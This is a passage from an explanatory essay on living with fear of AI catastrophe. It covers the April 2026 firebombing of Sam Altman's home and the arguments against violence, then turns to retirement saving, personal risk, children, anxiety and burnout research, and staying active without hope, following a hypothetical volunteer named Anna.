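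### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody firebombed Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes the federal complaint, which alleges that the man had travelled to California to kill Altman and was carrying a document that opposed AI and called for the killing of AI executives and investors. He is presumed innocent. Associated Press (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson.

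The public defender for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home called the attack "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), but a judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. In July the defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that the judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It isn't certain that the attacker acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on his behalf.

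The protest groups condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) wished Altman and his family safety and peace. It said the suspect had joined its public Discord server, an online forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and went to none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When somebody told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

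Outside the AI world, the reaction was uglier. Transformer found people on Reddit and Instagram joking about the attack, often under their own names, and asking where to donate towards the suspect's bail. People can cheer an attack on a billionaire without supporting a treaty on superintelligence, though someone tempted by violence could mistake the cheering for public support.

### If billions of lives are at stake, why not violence?

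Critics sometimes try to trap people who worry about AI by asking why they don't turn to violence, but the question deserves an answer. Most people think it is right to use force to stop a gunman who is about to kill a roomful of strangers. Somebody who believes AI companies are about to kill eight billion people might conclude that force is right here too, and that anyone who shares the belief but only writes letters is either a coward or insincere.

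The comparison with the gunman fails first because violence against people at AI companies would violate other people's rights. Defending strangers by force is justified when an attack is under way and nothing milder would stop it. People at AI companies, by contrast, are doing legal work that many of them, and many outside experts, think will turn out well, and worried people can still vote, lobby, strike, sue and campaign. Anyone who attacked them would also endanger families, neighbours and security guards who have made no decisions about AI.

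A rule that let people kill because of their own forecasts would have to apply to everyone. Some people believe that advanced AI would cure diseases that kill millions every year, and that campaigners for a pause are responsible for those deaths. The rule would let them attack PauseAI, and would let anyone else who predicted enough deaths attack the people they blamed.

Violence also offers no plausible way to stop AI, even setting morality aside. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), published three days after the attack, makes this argument at length. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips instead. If a researcher disappeared, someone else would find the same result a few months later.

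Yudkowsky adds that being surer of the danger doesn't strengthen the case for violence. Killing puppies wouldn't help a parent save a child from cancer, whether the diagnosis was 10% or 99.9% certain. Anna can therefore give the same answer whether the estimated risk is 2%, 28% or 90%. So a high p(doom) doesn't commit anyone to violence, contrary to what some critics claim.

Lawful efforts can add up. Fifty letters may persuade one legislator, and enough legislators can pass a law that binds every company in the country. Repeated attacks don't produce a treaty, and are more likely to turn the public and politicians against everyone who shares the attacker's worry. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that within days of the attack, some Silicon Valley figures were accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

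Research broadly supports Yudkowsky's claim that violence usually fails, though the evidence is less clear-cut than he suggests. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) found that 53% of non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. But these were mass movements and guerrilla wars, and movements in the most hopeless situations may be the most likely to take up arms. Terrorist groups are a closer comparison, and Max Abrahms (2006) found that the 28 he studied achieved only 7% of their policy aims.

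A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues. Reading about peaceful protest slightly improved people's opinion of the protesters' cause (d = 0.25), while reading about violent protest had no measurable effect (d = −0.04). Other commenters cited the American Revolution as a counterexample, and suspected that violent movements hide or excuse their violence after they win. Those objections weaken any claim that violence never works, but they don't show how it could work against an industry spread across several countries.

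A person acting alone is also especially likely to be mistaken. Suppose 10,000 people are very worried about AI, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help. About ten of them will reach that conclusion, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000 (0.999^10,000). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has made the biggest error. Someone who is convinced that violence is justified, while thousands of people who estimate the risk as she does reject it, has strong evidence that she is wrong.

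Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued against violence mainly on practical grounds, and asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it were practical. He replied that he hadn't claimed that, and pointed to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", where he argues that people deceive themselves so easily about the greater good that they should keep rules such as the one against murder even when breaking them seems to help. Others in AI safety preferred to say simply that trying to kill someone is evil. Anna can give both reasons. The moral one comes first for her, and the practical one may persuade someone who has stopped listening to moral reasons.

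### Law as a kind of force

Yudkowsky accepts some uses of force. He wants a treaty that would gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, he thinks the treaty's members should destroy it with conventional weapons. Opponents say this makes him an advocate of violence too.

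He replies that people can predict and avoid lawful force by knowing and obeying the law, but nobody can learn the rules of every stranger with a grievance. He wants Altman to face the same ban on building superintelligence as everyone else, and otherwise to fear neither violence "nor fire in the night".

This distinction is enough to answer anyone who treats a call for legislation as a call for arson, but it doesn't show that the treaty is wise. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Yudkowsky accepts that risk because he thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but someone with Anna's estimate might not. His commenters also noted that states can be unpredictable and unjust, and one asked what people should do if the law refuses to act. That question is premature in December 2026, because Congress has several bills before it, a new House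 takes office in January, and most worried people have never contacted their representative.

### Do warnings of doom cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people even if it never mentions violence. Abrams (2026) argues similarly in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary rules no longer apply. Abrams's examples include the Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group concerned about AI that investigators have linked to six deaths. Before the attack in San Francisco, the suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race.

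The mechanism is plausible, but the examples don't show how often it operates. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anybody. Also, the Islamic State ordered its followers to kill, whereas PauseAI bans people who advocate violence. If the suspect was psychotic, as his lawyer says, it will be hard to tell what part anyone's rhetoric played.

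Still, a very small effect could matter when a warning reaches millions of people. If 100 million people hear it and it pushes one in 50 million of them towards violence, it produces two attackers. No survey could detect an effect that small, so neither side can prove its case with statistics.

Yudkowsky thinks leaders should ask their followers to behave, and that society can't reasonably demand much more. If people had to stop giving any warning that might upset a disturbed person, nobody could warn the public about anything serious. People didn't have to stop criticising health insurers after a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Similarly, under American law since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish speech as incitement only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A forecast of extinction, even a badly exaggerated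 one, falls far short of that standard.

But legal speech can still be careless. Abrams doesn't ask anyone to hide the risks, and wants AI leaders to be open about them and stick to facts. She and Yudkowsky are closer on this than the quarrel suggests, because a speaker can keep the warning and drop what makes it more dangerous. Anna cut two such phrases from her message to the accountants. "The companies know it and are building it anyway" made thousands of employees sound like murderers, and "nobody in power will stop them" made lawful action sound useless.

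PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, also wants to give people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that ignoring people's concerns feeds resentment. These arguments are reasonable but untested, and it may count against them that the suspect had been in PauseAI's forum for two years. But reading a forum isn't the same as belonging to a group, and he had never been to an event, so nobody there knew him well enough to notice that he was ill.

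A ban protects a group's reputation, but it also ends its contact with the banned person. If one of the accountants writes that somebody ought to "deal with" the people who run these companies, Anna should do more than delete the message. She can ring him, ask what he meant and find out how he is. If he is desperate, she can stay in touch and help him reach a doctor or a crisis line. If he names a target or a date, she should call the police that day, even if she thinks he is probably joking.

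## Living and planning under a high estimate

Anna is 42 and puts 15% of her hospital salary into a pension she can draw in 25 years. Her brother asks why she bothers when she calls congressmen to warn them that AI could end the world. It's a fair question, and it also applies to getting a degree or having a baby, which take a lot of money and effort now and bring benefits over decades.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in his lifetime at about 70%, according to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*. Yet in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) he advises readers to keep living fairly normal lives. An ordinary future may still happen, and being unprepared for it is stressful. Even the most alarmed forecasts usually leave enough years for debts to fall due. People who stake everything on a forecast also find it hard to admit it was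 wrong. Zvi recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their pensions because they expected a nuclear war before they retired. The war didn't happen, though he thinks their choice perhaps wasn't so crazy, given how close the world came to one.

### A pension with a 20% chance of catastrophe

Suppose Anna uses a pessimistic figure from her range, a 20% chance of catastrophe before she retires. If she invests $10,000 at 5% a year above inflation, she will have about $33,900 after 25 years. With a 20% chance that she never gets to spend it, the expected value is about $27,100, which is equivalent to earning 4.1% a year instead of 5%. Many savers lose that much to fund fees and are still advised to save.

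She might still save a little less. Economists often assume that a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to someone whether she is rich or poor. On that assumption, if she should save 15% of her salary with no risk of catastrophe, she should save about 12.4% with a 20% risk and about 8% with a 50% risk. The figure drops below 1% only when the risk passes 94%. On a salary of $80,000, going from 15% to 12.4% frees about $2,100 a year. But if the hospital adds 50 cents to every dollar she pays in, she should probably keep paying, because each dollar becomes $1.50, which is still worth $1.20 after a 20% discount for the risk.

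The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* has a harsher rule, which multiplies normal saving by the chance that world-changing AI will not arrive before retirement. Anna thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2050, so she would save only 6% of her salary. The rule assumes money will be useless once such AI exists, because everyone will be either dead or rich. But AI might also take Anna's job and leave her with a small state allowance, in which case she would badly need savings. The post makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs soon.

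Six researchers told Business Insider how they handle this. The table draws on Mint's summary and on Imera's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a Greek account of the same report.

| Researcher | Risk of catastrophe or extinction from AI | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
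| David Krueger | Over 50%, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Stopped paying in about ten years ago |
| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure; thinks extinction possible | Hasn't changed his plans |

The size of the estimate doesn't predict who saves. The expected date may matter more, since Soares, who stopped paying in, and Krueger, who does no planning, both think the danger could come within five or ten years. Yampolskiy says that even a 0.1% chance of survival is a reason to save, because he wouldn't want to be poor if he survived. But if the whole 99.9% risk fell before his retirement, the formula above would justify saving only about $18 of every $100,000 he earned. A better reason is that his estimate covers a century, so much of the danger could come after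 he retires.

Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will take people's jobs. About half his money is in broad share indexes, and he also owns shares in companies that supply AI data centres. If AI turns out to be unimportant, he loses money on those shares but keeps his salary. This is a sensible hedge, although people who want to slow AI down may not want to finance it. Zvi advises them to avoid any AI company that might be short of money.

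### The case for drastic changes

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, gave much the same advice as Zvi. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he reasoned that his savings wouldn't matter if AI made everyone rich or killed everyone, so he made his personal decisions for a world in which AI mattered about as much as the internet. He also defended retirement accounts in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), partly because Americans can withdraw the money early in several ways.

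He has since changed his mind about saving, though he still reasons in the same way. He reports in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that he and his wife gave away 81% of their 2025 income, partly by drawing on savings. He now thinks they should also stop paying into their pensions. He expects the savings to improve their lives only if the future is ordinary, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. He also thinks donations can do more good now than later.

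Kaufman would be financially secure even if his forecast turned out to be wrong. If he used savings to finish paying for his house, he would have about $1 million left, and he also rents out part of the house. He estimates that the remaining savings and the rent would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax. Someone with $20,000 in the bank who copies him is taking a far bigger risk. Kaufman himself sees a 45% chance that the world won't have changed substantially by 2028.

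Others would rather spend the money on themselves. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* (2026) advises people under 40 to take the trip to Italy now, because by 2040 they will probably be either dead or so rich that the saved money hardly matters. A commenter objected that shares might rise a thousandfold in an AI boom, so the trip could prove very expensive. Neither forecast is reliable enough to justify emptying a pension. By saving 12.4%, Anna frees $2,100 a year, which can pay for a modest trip.

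Borrowing is harder to defend. *You can't really bet on doom* describes a bet in which a pessimist gets $100 now and repays $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to 2030. Unless she is impatient to spend the money, she expects to gain only if she thinks extinction by then is more likely than not. Zvi advises against any large debt except a mortgage. A commenter on Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) made the general point last month that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because she would then have her whole life ahead of her.

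### Ten seconds at a crossing

Elliot Callender, who has demonstrated outside OpenAI, told Marketplace that he now uses crossings while cars are still coming. He accepts what he estimates is a 1-in-100-million chance of being hit to save about ten seconds. He said the risk wouldn't be worth it if he had a lot more time left.

Suppose that being hit would kill him and that he would otherwise live another 50 years, which is about 1.58 billion seconds. The risk then shortens his life by about 16 seconds on average, so it isn't worth taking to save ten. It becomes worthwhile only if he has less than about 32 years left (10 seconds × 100 million).

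If a catastrophe would come in ten years' time, he would have to put its chance at about 46% to bring the average time he has left down to 32 years. At 20%, he would still have 42 years left on average, and crossing would shorten that average by 13 seconds.

Callender's estimate of his risk of death is probably far too low, even allowing for people who survive being hit. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year. If Americans cross two roads a day on average, about one crossing in 35 million ends in a death. Most of those crossings don't involve stepping in front of a moving car, so the risk when someone does is probably higher. If Callender's real risk of being killed is 1 in 10 million, he loses about 100 seconds of expected life to save ten seconds, even with only 32 years to live.

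Believing in powerful AI can also be a reason to take fewer risks. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* tells readers to avoid motorcycles, because AI may soon help medicine extend their lives. If Callender saw a 10% chance of living an extra 500 years, his expected lifespan would double and crossing would shorten it by 32 seconds.

### Studying and having children

Skye Gunasekaran has doubts about doing a PhD. Suppose a doctorate takes five years and raises her pay for the next 35, and a 20% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over those 40 years. The risk reduces the expected benefit by only about 12%, because she could earn much of the extra pay before any catastrophe. She has more reason to worry that AI will be doing the work by the time she qualifies. She could therefore look for a course that is useful from its first or second year, or one she can leave early with a lesser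 degree.

Some decisions are easy to reverse. Matthew Khoriaty turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 and took an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary. If he changes his mind about the danger, he can apply for engineering jobs again. (Changing career has its own arithmetic.)

Having children is much harder to postpone or undo. Krueger has chosen not to have any. Zvi recommends having them, because he thinks a short life is better than none and that children give their parents a reason to make an effort. Kaufman suggested in 2024 that would-be parents ask how much of the appeal comes from distant events, such as seeing a child grow up or having grandchildren, and how they would feel if they never became parents.

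If Anna's best guess of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is right, a baby born next year has a 90% chance of reaching its early twenties without one. In the United States in 1900, nearly one child in five died before age five, and most people still thought children were worth having. That comparison won't persuade someone who fears that a child might survive into a terrible future. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* tells women not to rush to have children, based on a forecast that fertility medicine will be much better in the 2030s. That advice is risky for a 37-year-old woman who wants children, because she can't make up the lost years if the forecast is wrong.

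Zvi wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling a child that she may not grow up.

### Surveys of anxiety about AI

Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that 52% of the more than 3,400 American adults in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 55%, according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). But many people hold this opinion without being distressed by it.

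About one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety in a survey by Thriveworks, which sells therapy and so has a financial interest in the result. Boston 25 News' *Survey* also describes a 2026 study of more than 20,000 adults in which people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. That study didn't measure fear of AI, and unhappy people may use chatbots more often.

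Psychologists have few ways to measure fear of extinction from AI. The best-known questionnaire, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed in Taiwan, has 21 items, but most concern learning to use AI or losing a job to it, and only a few concern AI getting out of control. Therapists have some anecdotal evidence. Rachel Wood, who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether clients raised existential fears about AI, and about half said yes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* also describes a mother of three with obsessive-compulsive disorder who thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading the latest predictions and felt as if thinking hard enough would keep her safe.

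### What researchers know from climate anxiety

The sociologist Sherry Turkle told the same newspaper that the mood resembles depression about climate change, in which people feel that something is deeply wrong and that acting would be futile. Researchers have studied distress about climate change for much longer than distress about AI.

Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children. More than 45% said their feelings about the climate were harming their daily lives.

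Studies of climate anxiety give mixed evidence on whether such distress makes people act. Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia (2020) developed a 13-item scale that covers, for example, whether thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep or concentrate. In their small American samples, people with higher scores didn't behave any differently towards the environment. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed over 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries and did more for the environment in their own lives in 24, but were more involved in activism in only 12.

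Anger seems to be more reliably linked to action. Samantha Stanley and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 5,000 Australians and found that those who were angry about climate change did more activism and had better mental health, while anxiety and depression were associated with worse wellbeing. Social Change Lab found a similar pattern in its British trial of messages about AI.

Acting with others may help too. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) studied 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Those with more climate anxiety also had more symptoms of depression, but the link was much weaker among students who took part in collective action. The study found no such difference for recycling and other private efforts.

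Most of this research is correlational, so it doesn't show that joining a group will cheer Anna up. Depressed students may be too exhausted to go to meetings, and activists may become anxious because they read bad news all day. Still, the research suggests she should worry less about how frightened she is than about what she does when frightened. Her fear isn't doing much harm if she rings an office and then has dinner with friends, but she has a problem if she reads forecasts until three in the morning and then calls in sick.

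### Burnout and loneliness

The psychologist Christina Maslach describes burnout as exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling that one's work achieves nothing. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski (2015) interviewed human rights and social justice activists and found a culture of selflessness in which people felt guilty about looking after themselves. People who think everyone may die can easily feel that guilt, because any evening off seems to mean more deaths.

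A steadier pace is likely to produce more work in total. If Anna volunteers 25 hours a week on top of her job and gives up after six months, she will have done 650 hours. At her planned 500 hours a year, she would pass that total in less than 16 months and could keep going. The sprint makes sense only if the decisive moment comes within about a year, or if she can stop and recover afterwards. Zvi adds that people should stay healthy and solvent in case they later get a chance to do something important.

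People who worry about AI are often lonely. In tobyj's *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a London PhD student said his colleagues treated the danger as science fiction, which made him feel "really lonely and a bit crazy". A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. The contributor sought counselling, found antidepressants helped, and began throwing more parties with loved ones.

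Anna watches for a few warning signs:

- She is still tired after a weekend off.
- She despises people who aren't worried.
- She has stopped seeing friends who don't talk about AI.
- Her estimate jumps from 10% to 60% in a week without any news.

The last one matters because "nothing we do will work" can be a sign of exhaustion as well as a forecast. Before she acts on a sudden change of mind, she should sleep properly for a few nights and go back to her list of what would change her estimate.

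Researchers have tested remedies for burnout mostly on doctors. Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) pooled 20 comparisons from 19 controlled studies and found a small average benefit, a reduction in burnout of 0.29 standard deviations. Changes to the organisation, such as shorter shifts or a lighter workload, reduced burnout more than training doctors to cope (0.45 against 0.18). If the same is true of volunteers, a campaign group would help them more by capping their hours than by teaching them to meditate.

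Good evidence supports cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety. Joseph Carpenter and colleagues (2018) pooled 41 placebo-controlled trials and found a moderate effect of 0.56, though none of the trials concerned AI. A therapist can help Anna notice when worrying has stopped being useful, without having to persuade her that the danger is imaginary.

Therapists interviewed by CBS News advise people to limit how much they read about AI and to focus on what they can control. A small experiment supports the first part. Melissa Hunt and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned some of 143 American students to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three social media platforms. After three weeks, those students were less lonely and less depressed than the others. Anyone thinking about suicide needs help the same day, from a doctor or a crisis line (988 in the United States).

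Joining a group can relieve loneliness, but members risk adopting a belief because the others hold it. Zvi recalls an earlier episode in which many people upended their lives over a forecast that he thinks had spread largely this way. Anna should therefore keep some friends who think she is wrong.

### Acting with or without hope

Campaigners often say that people need hope before they will act, and the evidence for this depends on the kind of hope. Maria Ojala (2012) found that young Swedes whose hope rested on what they and others could do were more active on climate change, while those whose hope came from playing the problem down did less. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that an optimistic message about progress in cutting emissions made people feel less at risk and less distressed, which weakened their motivation to do more.

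So Anna doesn't need to believe that everything will probably be fine, only that her actions might help. Even people who expect to fail can believe that. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" offers them a goal they can make progress towards, and van der Lugt's hopeful pessimists work for a cause because it is right.

Commitment can also come from other people. Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues (2008) pooled studies of what makes people join protests and other collective action. Believing that the group could succeed predicted participation, but anger at injustice and a sense of belonging to the group predicted it about as well. These studies were also largely correlational, and people may come to feel they belong *because* they took part. Still, someone who has promised to bring the leaflets will often come even on a day when she feels no hope.

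Anna's mood changes from week to week, mostly with the news. She arranges to have dinner every other Thursday with the two accountants who are going with her to the district office, and they divide up the calls before they order.
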